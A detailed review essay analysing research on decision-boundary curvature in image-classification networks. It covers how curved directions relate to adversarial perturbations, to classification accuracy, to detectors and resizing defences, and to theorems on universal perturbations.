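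The ratio also ignores sign, so it can't show which way the boundary bends. Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis reports the signed curvature for LeNet near 1,000 images, averaged over random directions in a subspace built from the mean projected Hessian near 100 other images. When the subspace was small, the average was clearly positive, so the boundary bent towards the images. A boundary can therefore bend towards images along a few shared directions even when it bends away from most images overall.

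Different networks also share some of these directions. Moosavi Dezfooli compared the curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN by finding the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The first pairs were almost parallel. Even two random 500-dimensional subspaces of CIFAR-10's image space would contain a pair of directions only about 42 degrees apart, so the thesis plots two random subspaces for comparison. It also shows cross-sections of the boundary of VGG-16, an ImageNet network, along a direction computed from another network, CaffeNet. In most of them, the boundary bends towards the image.

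### Edge filters

The leading shared directions resemble Gabor filters when viewed as pictures. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out at its borders, and it responds to an edge at one place and one angle. Edges help in recognising objects, so the resemblance is the most intuitive support for the idea that curved directions are features. Fawzi and colleagues attribute this resemblance to training.

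The design of the network may contribute too. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies the image by a matrix W of small filters, which cover patches of five by five pixels in the LeNet described in the thesis. Everything later in the network depends on the image only through Wx. If G is the score difference as a function of the first layer's result, and H_G is its Hessian, then the chain rule gives

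vᵀHv = (Wv)ᵀH_G(Wv)

If the first layer barely responds to a direction v (Wv is small), the boundary will usually have little curvature along v, whatever the later layers do. Curved directions should therefore tend to look like patterns that the first layer's filters respond to, and small filters respond best to local patterns. Training changes the filters' weights but not their size. The study does not include an untrained LeNet, which would have shown how much of the resemblance to edge filters comes from training.

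### Noise inside and outside the shared subspace

Fawzi and colleagues next tested whether the shared directions matter for the network's answers. They used the first 200 directions to span a subspace S, which has 6.5% of the dimensions of image space. They added random noise to validation images, either entirely within S or at right angles to it, and counted how many labels changed. The length of the noise vector ranged from about 5% to 35% of the typical length of an image vector. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise within S.

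They also measured how much of various other changes to an image lies in S. For each change, the table gives the length of the part in S divided by the total length. The percentages in brackets are the squares of these ratios, or the fraction of the squared length that lies in S.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 (41%) | 0.60 (36%) |
| Random noise | 0.25 (6%) | 0.25 (6%) |
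| Gradient of the image | 0.22 (5%) | 0.24 (6%) |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 (1%) | 0.09 (1%) |

The value for random noise matches the value expected by chance, which is the square root of 200/3,072, or 0.255. Adversarial perturbations have far more of their length in S than random noise does. The gradient of the image is the change in brightness from each pixel to the next, and adding a little of it to the image shifts the picture slightly. The gradient's share in S is just below chance, and Fawzi and colleagues connect this with the need to recognise an object after a small shift.

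They concluded that the network is highly vulnerable to changes within S and has learned to ignore changes outside it. The second claim is too strong, because by their own numbers 59% of the squared length of LeNet's adversarial perturbations lies outside S. If the network ignored changes outside S, that part of the perturbations would add length without helping to change the network's output.

Another problem is that curvature may not be the only cause of the sensitivity within S. The shortest adversarial perturbation runs perpendicular to the boundary, not along it, yet 41% of its squared length lies in S. This can happen because S combines directions from many images, and a direction that lies along the boundary near one image may point partly across it near another. S therefore contains steep directions as well as curved ones, and either kind could allow noise within S to change the network's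 answer.

The numbers in the table show how much the slope could contribute. A random vector within S has about 0.41/200 of its squared length along the normal, compared with 0.59/2,872 for a random vector outside S. The component along the normal is therefore about three times as long for the vector within S, since its square is ten times as large. So even if the boundary were flat, noise within S would need to be only about a third as large as noise outside it to reach the boundary. The experiment shows that LeNet is more sensitive within S, but it can't separate the effect of curvature from that of slope.

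The last row of the table is relevant to reliance, which concerns natural images rather than noise. Differences between photographs lie mostly outside S, with a smaller share in S than random noise has. That small share could still affect the network's answer, because differences between photographs are large. If two photographs are as far apart as the typical length of an image, the part of their difference in S is a tenth of that length, which is within the range of noise that Fawzi and colleagues tested. Finding out whether the network uses these directions requires measuring its accuracy on images projected onto them.

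### Detecting perturbed images from the sign

Fawzi and colleagues also used the asymmetry in the curvature to detect adversarial perturbations. DeepFool moves an image just across the boundary, so the closest piece of boundary stays the same but the image is now on the other side of it. A surface that bent away from the original image bends towards the perturbed one, so the mean curvature changes sign. Using this sign, they correctly identified 97% of the original images and 96% of the perturbed ones for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN.

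For an image of unknown origin, the detector estimates the mean curvature of the boundary with each rival class and averages the results. If the average curvature towards the image is large enough, the detector classifies the image as perturbed. Its estimate of the original label is then the rival class whose boundary bends most strongly towards the image.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet with GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19. With the best threshold, it detected perturbed images for GoogLeNet with more than 95% accuracy. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. It outperformed an earlier detector, SafetyNet, and needs no training on perturbed images.

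The detector's accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations for GoogLeNet by two and then by five. They explain that the method depends on the local shape of the boundary. The corrugated wall suggests a more specific reason. An image well inside the rival's region may be closest to a different piece of boundary, which is likely to be a ridge facing the image, as it would be for an ordinary photograph. An attacker could therefore weaken the detector by using a larger perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues proposed combining it with other detectors, which they say are weakest against very small perturbations.

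They also say the detector's success confirms that the lean exists in large ImageNet networks. This evidence is indirect because the detector applies the curvature formula at the image instead of at the boundary.

### Measurements on a larger network in 2026

Paiton and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a much deeper network that classifies about 95% of test images correctly. In the normally trained network, every boundary point they measured near 50 images had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The mean curvature tended to be negative, more so than in an adversarially trained network.

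In their convention, negative values mean that the boundary bends away from the image, so this result, obtained with different software and a different network, supports the same reading of the 2017 study.

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature where the boundary separates two test images. The mean curvature there was smaller than at the boundary points they had found with adversarial perturbations. A boundary point between two images is generally not the closest one to either of them, so this result fits the idea that measuring at close points exaggerates the mean curvature. They do not draw this conclusion themselves.

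They also compared the curvature within the subspace spanned by an image's ten adversarial directions with the curvature within random subspaces, and found more extreme curvatures in the adversarial subspaces. Slope complicates this comparison less than it does the noise experiment, because the shortest perturbation is normal to the boundary at the point it reaches. The other nine directions are perpendicular to that perturbation, so they lie along the boundary at that point. The boundary does bend more along them than along random directions, but random directions are again a low standard for comparison.

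Paiton and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger network, WideResNet-70, with ten images and eight directions per image, and found largely the same profiles. Networks trained on handwritten digits also gave similar results, though the curvatures were smaller overall.

The two studies used quite different methods but agree that boundaries near photographs curve both toward and away from the image, that they curve away on average, and that the directions of adversarial perturbations are more closely related to the curved directions than random directions are. Fawzi and colleagues measured two small networks at one boundary point for each of 1,000 images. Paiton and colleagues used far fewer images but several boundary points for each, in networks with the smooth activation function ELU. The sizes of the curvatures can't be compared without a common pixel scale.

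Paiton and colleagues analysed each image separately in their 2026 study, so their results do not show whether images share curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues found evidence of sharing in LeNet, but nobody has yet shown the same for a ResNet-50.

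## Do the curved directions drive classification?

LeNet could be sensitive to noise within its curved subspace without using that subspace to classify photographs. Jetley and colleagues tested whether networks classify with their curved directions more directly in 2018. They moved natural images along curved and flat directions, reduced images to their curved or flat components, and confined attacks to chosen subspaces. They used a LeNet trained on MNIST's handwritten digits; several NiN, AlexNet and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 or the similar 100-class CIFAR-100; and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. All of these designs date from 2014 or earlier.

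According to the notes accompanying their code, Jetley and colleagues measured curvature with a lightly modified version of a program that Moosavi-Dezfooli and Fawzi gave them. Their experiments therefore extend the earlier curvature measurements but do not check them independently.

### Moving images along one direction

For each target class, Jetley and colleagues ranked directions by average curvature, with positive values where the boundary bent towards images of other classes. They then added s times a direction of length 1 to every image and recorded the class scores for a wide range of positive and negative values of s.

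Jetley and colleagues found that the median target score rose as they moved images further along the most positively curved direction, whether they added the pattern or subtracted it. The score eventually exceeded the highest score of any other class, and a growing share of images received the target label. Moving images along negatively curved directions lowered the target score, and images of the target class lost their label. Moving them along the flattest directions hardly changed the scores.

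The four-coordinate example, F = 1 − x₃ − ¼x₁² + ¼x₂², shows the same three kinds of behaviour along x₁, x₂ and x₄.

These curves also explain why universal perturbations push most images into a small number of classes, even though nobody designed them to. A perturbation that consists largely of a positively curved direction for one class will push images into that class regardless of what the images show.

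A conference reviewer of the paper by Jetley and colleagues asked why the CIFAR-100 curves along positively curved directions differed from the rest.

The distances in these plots are also large. For CIFAR-10, s runs to at least 1,000 in each direction. If pixel values range from 0 to 255, a pattern of length 1,000 changes each of the 3,072 values by about 18, which is easy to see. By comparison, pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically differ from their average by about 60, so an image's component along a randomly chosen direction is also about 60. Photographs vary far more than that along some directions, such as overall brightness, but the outer parts of the curves probably show how the network responds to patterns much stronger than those in most photographs. The curves show that the network is sensitive to these directions, but a separate test is needed to show whether it relies on them.

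### Symmetry and additive separability

Adding a pattern to an image has nearly the same effect as subtracting it, which Jetley and colleagues attribute to contrast reversal. If one picture shows a black bird against a blue sky and another shows a white bird against the same sky, the edge between bird and sky runs from dark to light in the first and from light to dark in the second. The image's component along an edge pattern is therefore positive in one picture and negative in the other. A network that recognises both birds has to respond to the size of the component and ignore its sign. Before neural networks took over, engineers who designed image features by hand often discarded the sign for the same reason.

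MNIST is an exception, since its digits are always light on a dark background. Classifying them doesn't require a network to treat reversed contrast as equivalent, and Jetley and colleagues note that the network's score curves may not be symmetric. This supports their explanation, but a stronger test would be to train the same network on digits with randomly reversed contrast and check whether the symmetry appears.

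The curves for different images also have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in height. To express this as a formula, split an image x into its component a along a direction d and the remainder r at a right angle to d. The score of class c is then approximately

F_c(x) ≈ G(a) + H(r)

where G is a function of one number and H depends on everything else in the picture. Jetley and colleagues call this property additive separability. Adding s times d to the image changes the score by G(a + s) − G(a), whatever r is. The rest of the picture sets only the starting height of the curve.

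The formula would also explain why images share curved directions. If G and H are smooth, the mixed second derivatives of the score in a and r are zero, so multiplying the Hessian of the score by d gives G″(a)d. The direction d is therefore an eigenvector of the Hessian at every image, with an eigenvalue that depends only on a. If the rival's score is also separable along d, the same is true of the score difference.

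The evidence for separability is that the plotted curves look similar. Jetley and colleagues do not report how much of the variation in scores the formula accounts for, and they claim only that it holds for some important components. It is very unlikely to hold for all of them, because if a score were a sum of separate functions, one for each direction, the effect of a combination of patterns, such as an eye next to a beak, would always equal the sum of their separate effects.

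### Keeping only the curved directions

If curvature measures the weight that a network gives to a direction, the network should still classify images correctly after the flat directions are gone. To test this, Jetley and colleagues chose d directions for each class and combined them into a single subspace. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace. They replaced each image x with

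x_d = QQᵀx

which keeps the part of the image within the subspace and removes the rest. They had already subtracted the average image from the data, so removing a component amounts to setting it to its average value. They did not retrain the networks.

They repeated this with four kinds of subspace, built from the most positively curved directions, the most negatively curved, both together, and the flattest. For each kind, they increased d, the number of directions taken from each class, until the subspace filled the whole image space. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 30 directions per class span at most 300 of the 3,072 image dimensions.

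The networks classified images well using a fairly small number of the most curved directions, and much less well using the same number of flat ones. Accuracy was almost the same on training and test images with the most curved directions, and a gap appeared only as less curved ones were added. The information the networks extract from the most curved directions therefore also works on new images. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial vulnerability comes from overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training images.

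The sign of the curvature made little difference, possibly in part because of how the subspaces were built. Curvature has opposite signs on the two sides of a boundary, so a direction with positive curvature for "frog" can have negative curvature for "deer". Combining the directions for all classes puts many of them into both the positive and negative subspaces.

This is the most direct evidence for the proposed reading of curvature, because the experiment changes natural images only along chosen directions and measures how the original network classifies them. It also partly tests whether the curved directions are necessary as well as sufficient. The network's accuracy is low on images that keep only their flat components, which shows that the flat directions cannot replace the curved ones. The low accuracy also suggests that few of the flat directions are steep ones on which the network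 relies heavily. If many were, the network should still have classified these images easily.

However, projected images do not look like anything the networks saw in training, so some of the errors may occur because the images are strange, not because they lack a useful component. A network might also classify an unnatural image correctly for reasons that do not apply to natural ones. Deleting a few curved directions at a time would keep the images closer to photographs and give a better estimate of how much the network depends on each direction.

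Comparing the curved directions with the flattest ones is also a weak test. A stronger test would compare them with the principal components of the photographs, the directions along which the photographs vary most. A few hundred of these preserve most of the variation in CIFAR-10, so a network might classify well from them too. If it did, high accuracy within the curved subspace would not prove that the network relies especially on that subspace. Random subspaces of the same size would be another useful comparison. Without such comparisons, the experiment supports the claim that curved directions matter more than flat ones, but not the stronger claim that the amount of curvature along a direction measures how much the network relies on it.

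### Where attacks and saliency maps point

Jetley and colleagues then computed the share of the length of various adversarial perturbations that lay within the same subspaces, a measure Fawzi and colleagues had used in 2017. They tested universal perturbations and those produced by DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They did the same for saliency maps, which are images computed from the gradient of a class score to show which pixels affect it most.

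Subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained a large share of the perturbations and saliency maps, while flat subspaces contained little of either. Jetley and colleagues concluded that an attack reveals what the network relies on to classify images.

The agreement between attacks and saliency maps is less informative than it looks, because they are closely related measurements of slope. DeepFool follows the gradient of a score difference, the fast gradient sign method uses the sign of a gradient, and a saliency map comes from the gradient of a score. It is more informative that these slopes line up with directions chosen for their curvature.

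To test how well an attack works within a given subspace, Jetley and colleagues modified DeepFool to project each gradient onto the subspace before taking a step. They applied this confined attack to subspaces built from DeepFool perturbations, ranking the directions by how strongly the perturbations shared them. Short perturbations were enough to change the network's classification within the highest-ranked directions, but they had to be much longer within the lowest-ranked ones.

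For a flat boundary, the overlap test already determines the result of the confined attack. If a share p of the gradient's length lies in the subspace, the shortest perturbation confined to it is 1/p times as long as the unrestricted one. By this formula, the figures of Fawzi and colleagues for LeNet imply that a perturbation confined to the 200 most widely shared curved directions would be about 1.6 times as long as usual, because 64% of the length of an ordinary one lies there. But a perturbation that avoided all 200 would be only about 1.3 times as long, since 77% of the length lies outside them. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because it is their squares that sum to one.)

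So an attacker can do without those 200 directions and lose only a modest amount of effectiveness. Each of the remaining 2,872 is much less useful, but there are many more of them. Jetley and colleagues wrote that networks should be vulnerable along "precisely these directions", meaning the most curved. The evidence supports the weaker claim that vulnerability is concentrated in the curved directions but extends well beyond them.

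They also compared the length of the confined perturbations with the length of the images projected onto the same subspaces. The perturbations became shorter as the projections kept more of the image, and they were most effective once a person could recognise the object in the projected image. Some of this relationship is unavoidable, because adding directions to a subspace never reduces how much of the image it holds and never lengthens the shortest perturbation within it.

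### Slope in place of curvature

The overlap led Jetley and colleagues to a simpler method. They computed a DeepFool perturbation for each image, stacked the perturbations in a matrix and applied a singular value decomposition. This method needs no second derivatives and produces one list of directions for the whole network, whereas the curvature method produces a separate list for each class.

When Jetley and colleagues projected images onto the highest-ranked directions, accuracy rose quickly with the number of directions, but it rose slowly when they used the lowest-ranked ones. These trends closely matched those for strongly curved and flat directions, respectively. The researchers used this method for the rest of their experiments, including those on ImageNet.

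Symmetry explains why slopes can be used in place of curvatures. Suppose the score along a direction is G(a) = ½ka², where k is the second derivative. The slope at an image with component a is then ka, which is positive for some images and negative for others. The average slope may be zero, but a singular value decomposition of the slopes does not depend on their signs. The typical size of the slope is |k| times the typical size of a, so if images vary equally along all directions, ranking directions by typical slope size gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the curvature.

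A V-shaped score gives a similar result. If G(a) is proportional to |a|, the slope has the same size everywhere except at the crease, where it is undefined. The curvature is zero on either side, but a finite difference taken across the crease gives a large value. In a ReLU network, the measured curvature of a symmetric score may therefore mostly reflect the slope on each side.

The two rankings differ in other cases. In the four-coordinate example, the gradient is (−½x₁, ½x₂, −1, 0). If pictures vary independently along every coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the typical slopes are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. A ranking by slope puts x₃ first, x₁ and x₂ joint second, and x₄ last, whereas a ranking by curvature leaves out x₃.

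The slope ranking also reflects how much natural images vary along a direction. If x₁ has a standard deviation of only 0.1, its typical slope falls to 0.05, while its curvature stays the same. For both reasons, slope is closer than curvature to what the projection test measures.

Jetley and colleagues compared the accuracy obtained with the two rankings, not the directions themselves, and different sets of directions could give similar accuracy. But their experiments do not show any advantage for curvature. The networks they studied may use certain directions because the scores are steep along them. Curvature would then indicate steepness wherever the scores are symmetric.

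A reviewer of Jetley and colleagues' paper pointed out that in a linear classifier, too, an attacker exploits the directions that separate the classes, so accuracy and vulnerability can depend on the same directions even without curvature.

### What shrinking an image removes

The ImageNet experiments used an AlexNet that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. A singular value decomposition at that size needed too much memory, so Jetley and colleagues first shrank the perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels on a side. When images were projected onto all the resulting directions, the network's accuracy was 49.37% at 100 pixels and 51.31% at 120. The network is about as accurate on photographs shrunk to the same sizes, so the directions preserve nearly everything it can use at that resolution.

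Shrinking is also a simple defence against attacks. A program shrinks each image and enlarges it again before the network classifies it, which removes fine detail and part of any perturbation. Jetley and colleagues tested this defence on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using DeepFool perturbations computed for the unprotected network and then multiplied by factors of up to ten. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of labels that changed.

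| Reduced size (pixels) | Accuracy without attack | Perturbation length after resizing | Labels changed, original strength | Three times as strong | Ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 64.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 53.2 | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 46.9 | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 41.9 | 36.15% | 66.20% | 92.90% |
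| 100 | 48.10% | 38.0 | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

The perturbations lost much of their effect at their original strength, but stronger ones restored it. Even the tenfold versions were faint. At 100 pixels, their average length was about 380, compared with 26,008 for the images. Spread over the whole picture, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about one brightness level out of 255.

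An attacker who knows about the defence doesn't need a stronger perturbation to defeat it. Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to the directions that remain after shrinking and obtained shorter perturbations that still worked. They argue that any defence of this kind trades accuracy for robustness and leaves the network vulnerable along the directions it still uses.

In the column for perturbations at their original strength, more labels change as the images get smaller, although less of the perturbation survives. This is probably because Jetley and colleagues compared each label with the network's label for the original photograph, so the count would include labels that changed because of the shrinking alone. At 100 pixels, these must be at least 9.65% of the images, since accuracy fell by that many percentage points. A column for unperturbed images would have separated the effect of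 shrinking from that of the perturbation.

The table also shows that shrinking to 100 pixels leaves the images with 97% of their length and the perturbations with 59%. In squared length, this removes 6% of the image and 65% of the perturbation, but the network's accuracy falls by only a sixth. Most of the perturbation is therefore fine detail, and the network still classifies most images correctly without it.

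That is consistent with the link between attack and classification. Random noise would keep only about 44% of its length, because a 100 by 100 pixel image has 19% as many values as a 227 by 227 one. So perturbations are more concentrated than noise in the coarse patterns that support most of the accuracy. But the correspondence is loose, and the share of a perturbation that lies in a set of directions does not reliably measure how much accuracy depends on those directions.

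### Adversarial perturbations as predictive features

A year later, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They cite Jetley and colleagues, but their theory does not involve curvature. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

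E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over natural images. A useful feature is robust if the correlation remains positive after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way permitted. If a small perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation, the feature is non-robust. Such a feature helps a network to classify ordinary photographs and also gives an attacker something to exploit.

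To test whether these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. For example, they slightly perturbed a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did the same for the whole training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

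When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, a network trained on the relabelled images classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%. Random labels have almost no connection with the visible object, so the network has to learn mainly from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that slight traces of robust features may remain, and cite an analysis in which these account for a small amount of accuracy.

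A second version of the experiment makes that explanation less likely. Every class received a fixed new label, so that all dogs might be labelled cats and all cats ships. A network that learned to recognise the visible objects would then call a normal dog a cat and get nearly every test image wrong, but the trained network classified 43.7% of them correctly. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% after training with random labels, 64.4% with fixed ones and 96.6% on the original data.

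This experiment avoids the main weakness of the projection test because its final measurement uses unaltered photographs. It shows that perturbations contain patterns that also occur in natural images and help predict their classes. However, it tests what a new network can learn from the perturbations, so it is weaker evidence of how much the original network depends on them. The two experiments therefore complement each other as evidence that vulnerability and classification are linked.

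Neither establishes that curvature explains the link, and the mathematical model in the same paper shows that it need not. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose images follow Gaussian distributions centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which is linear in x, so its boundary is flat.

For example, suppose images have two coordinates, with the positive class centred at (2, 0.2) and the negative class at (−2, −0.2). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. Each coordinate separates the classes equally well, because the centres are four standard deviations apart on both. The classifier computes 2x₁ + 20x₂. At the centre of the positive class this equals 8, so reaching the boundary takes a step of 4 along the first coordinate or 0.4 along the second. The boundary has no curvature,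 but the second coordinate is ten times as easy to attack as the first, even though it is equally predictive.

### Disputes and missing tests

Not every adversarial perturbation is a predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of learned weights. If bugs are common, a direction along which an attack succeeds may have little to do with how the network classifies photographs. The overlap test cannot distinguish bugs from features because it records only a perturbation's direction.

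Another objection, raised in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), is that non-robust features may not really be useful. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled images, so they might be useful only for that kind of training. This objection matters less for the question of reliance, because a network can depend on a pattern that would be useless to a network trained in another way.

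One reviewer of Jetley and colleagues' paper praised the design of the projection experiments but complained that the paper did not explain why accuracy and vulnerability should go together. Ilyas and colleagues later proposed that the two go together because ordinary training rewards any predictive pattern, however fragile. Another reviewer found the arguments insufficiently rigorous, and a third asked how the theory could account for defences that reportedly improve robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. In the published version, Jetley and colleagues respond to such claims in general terms, warning that the gains may be smaller than they appear once an attacker adapts to the defence.

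No one appears to have repeated the projection test with curved directions on a modern network. In 2026, Paiton and colleagues had most of what the test requires, including a smooth ResNet-50 and a way to compute its principal directions, but they did not test accuracy on projected images. They report that vulnerability and boundary curvature are associated. They do not cite Jetley and colleagues, and they leave the relationship between curvature and the features described by Ilyas and colleagues to future work.

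Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment to study whether the curved directions drive classification. They could confine the perturbations to strongly curved directions in one training set and to flat directions in another, keep the slopes along both kinds of direction as similar as possible, and train a new network on each set. If the first network classified normal photographs much better than the second, curvature would be contributing something that slope does not explain.

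## How does curvature set the width of a class's region?

When Jetley and colleagues shifted images along a positively curved direction, many eventually changed class, whether the shift was forward or backward. The class's region around such an image therefore has a limited width along that direction. This width depends on both the curvature and the distance from the image to the boundary.

### From a bend to a width

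Take an image at distance r from the closest point of the boundary, and consider the plane that contains the normal at that point and one tangent direction v. Let t be the distance moved along v, and y the distance moved along the normal towards the boundary. The image is at t = 0, y = 0, and the closest boundary point is at t = 0, y = r. If the boundary has curvature κ along v, then near that point it follows the parabola

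y = r − ½κt²

An image that moves along v stays at y = 0. If κ is positive, the parabola comes down to meet it where ½κt² = r, which is at

t = √(2r/κ)

on either side. This is the half-width of the region along v.

The parabola matches the boundary only near the closest point, and a different curve with the same curvature there gives a slightly different width. For example, the boundary might follow a circle of radius 1/κ around the image's side. The half-width is then half the length of a chord at distance r from the edge, which by Pythagoras is √(2r/κ − r²). For r = 0.1 the two formulas give:

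| Curvature κ | Radius 1/κ | Half-width, parabola | Half-width, circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A margin of 0.1 is realistic for CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues studied in 2026, 46 of 100 test images were less than 0.1 from the decision boundary.

Under the parabola formula, the width halves when the curvature quadruples and doubles when the margin quadruples. A boundary with κ = 2 and a margin of 0.4 therefore has the same half-width, 0.63, as one with κ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.1. Calculating the width from the curvature, or the curvature from the width, requires knowing the margin.

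Dividing the half-width by r gives √(2/(κr)). The product κr has no units, so it would allow comparisons between studies that use different pixel scales. If κr is 0.05, an image has to move 6.3 times as far along v as along the shortest path to the boundary. In CIFAR-10, random noise has to move an image about 55 times the shortest distance to cross a flat boundary. Moving along a curved tangent direction takes less distance than that once κr exceeds 2/3,072, or about 0.00065. At that threshold, the boundary's radius of curvature is about 1,500 times the margin, so the boundary would look flat in most plots. This assumes that the curvature stays the same over the whole distance, which becomes less likely as the distance grows.

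### The same width from the scores

The width also follows from the score difference F. Let m be the image's score lead, which is the value of F at the image, and let λ be the second derivative of F along v. If F has no slope along v at the image and λ is negative, then F falls on both sides as m − ½|λ|t². It reaches zero at

t = √(2m/|λ|)

If the gradient and the second derivative stay the same between the image and the boundary, then m = r‖∇F‖ and |λ| = κ‖∇F‖. The gradient's length cancels, so the two formulas agree. In the four-coordinate example, where F = 1 − x₃ − ¼x₁² + ¼x₂², the image at the origin has a score lead of 1, and λ is −½ along x₁. These values give a half-width of 2, the same as r = 1 and κ = 0.5 do.

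Most images are not exactly halfway between the two sides. Suppose the image is at (1, 0, 0, 0) instead. Its score lead is 0.75, and it reaches the boundary after a step of 1 in one direction along x₁ or 3 in the other. The formula gives 1.73, the geometric mean of the two distances, √(1 × 3). It gives the geometric mean whenever F is quadratic along the line, so for an off-centre image it overstates the distance to the nearer side, which is the one that matters to an attacker.

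### The limit on positive curvature

It might seem from these formulas that a sharp enough bend could make the region as thin as one likes. But positive curvature at the closest boundary point cannot exceed 1/r, and the parabola shows why. The squared distance from the image to a point on it is

t² + (r − ½κt²)² = r² + (1 − κr)t² + ¼κ²t⁴

If κr were greater than 1, the middle term would be negative and, for small t, would outweigh the last term. Boundary points next to the closest point would then be closer to the image than the closest point itself, which is impossible. So κ can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 for a margin of 0.1. At this limit, a circular boundary is centred on the image, and the half-width along v is r, the same as the shortest margin. If a measured curvature is above 1/r, the search has missed a closer boundary point.

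Negative curvature sets no such limit. The parabola becomes y = r + ½|κ|t², which rises away from the image and never reaches y = 0. The image's own region therefore continues along v until the boundary turns back or a third class takes over.

Where the curvature κ is negative, the rival class's region is narrow and the original class's region is open. If an attack pushes the image a distance s past the boundary, the rival region's half-width at that point is √(2s/|κ|). With κ = −5 and s = 0.01, the half-width is 0.063, so a sideways move of that length returns the image to its original class.

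### Universal perturbations and shared curvature

Positive curvature closes a region on both sides, which helps explain how one fixed vector can change the network's answer on most images. With two classes and a flat boundary, a vector that pushes images of one class towards the boundary pushes images of the other away from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that such a vector can fool the classifier on only half the images if the classes are equally common. If the boundary bends towards the images of both classes along the vector, the vector can fool the classifier on all of them.

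They proved one theorem for flat boundaries and one for curved boundaries. For simplicity, both assume that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, so all lengths are multiples of the margin. In the flat case, suppose the normals near almost all images lie in a subspace of m dimensions (m no longer denotes the score lead). Then there is a vector of length at most √(em)/δ, with e ≈ 2.718, such that adding or subtracting it changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. For m = 200 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 233. Random noise in CIFAR-10 needs a length of only about 55 to change labels, so the bound is too large to be informative there.

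The theorem for curved boundaries needs a subspace S of m dimensions along which the boundary bends towards most images. The exact assumption concerns a random direction v in S and the plane that contains v and an image's normal. For almost every image, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of v, the second derivative of the score difference in every direction within this plane must be at least κ, after division by the gradient's length. The quadratic approximation to the boundary must also hold out to a distance ρ from the image. Under these conditions, a single vector of length at most

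ρ = √(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + κ^(−1/2)

changes the network's answer on at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images.

The second term is the parabola's half-width, √(2r/κ), written with a different definition of κ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues leave out the factor ½ that normally multiplies the second derivatives in a quadratic approximation, so their κ is half the usual curvature. Replacing κ with 2κ in the half-width formula and setting r = 1 gives κ^(−1/2). For the same reason, the region in each plane lies within a circle of radius 1/(2κ), although a figure caption in the paper gives 1/κ.

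The proof draws a random vector of length ρ from S. Its component along an image's normal is typically no longer than about ρ/√m, but it may point away from the boundary. The first term adds enough length to make up for this in all but a share δ of cases. This term shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace has less of its length along any one line. Each image changes label with probability at least 1 − δ − β, so a random vector changes the labels of at least that share of images on average, and some vector does at least as well as the average.

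For κ = 0.5, m = 200 and δ = 0.1, the two terms are 0.35 and 1.41, so the bound is about 1.76. If β is zero, a single vector less than twice as long as the margin would change the answer on 90% of all images. However, 0.5 is the largest value κ can take here, because it corresponds to a curvature of 1 under the usual definition, which is the maximum when the margin is 1. The region in each plane would then lie within a circle of radius 1 around the image, so even a vector of length just above 1 would be enough. With κ = 0.05, the bound rises to 7.9, which is still a seventh of the length of random noise.

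The assumption is stricter than a condition on curvature at one point. It restricts second derivatives in both the normal and tangent directions, and the approximation must hold along the whole perturbation. A boundary that bends sharply near the closest point and then straightens out would not satisfy it.

### How well the theorem matched LeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet, using random vectors from the curved subspace they had computed from 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They scaled the vectors to one-fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools the network on most images. When the subspace was small, these vectors changed the network's answer on nearly 85% of validation images.

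An earlier algorithm, from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2017), had a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images, 20 times as many. The algorithm builds up a perturbation from small vectors that send one image after another to the boundary.

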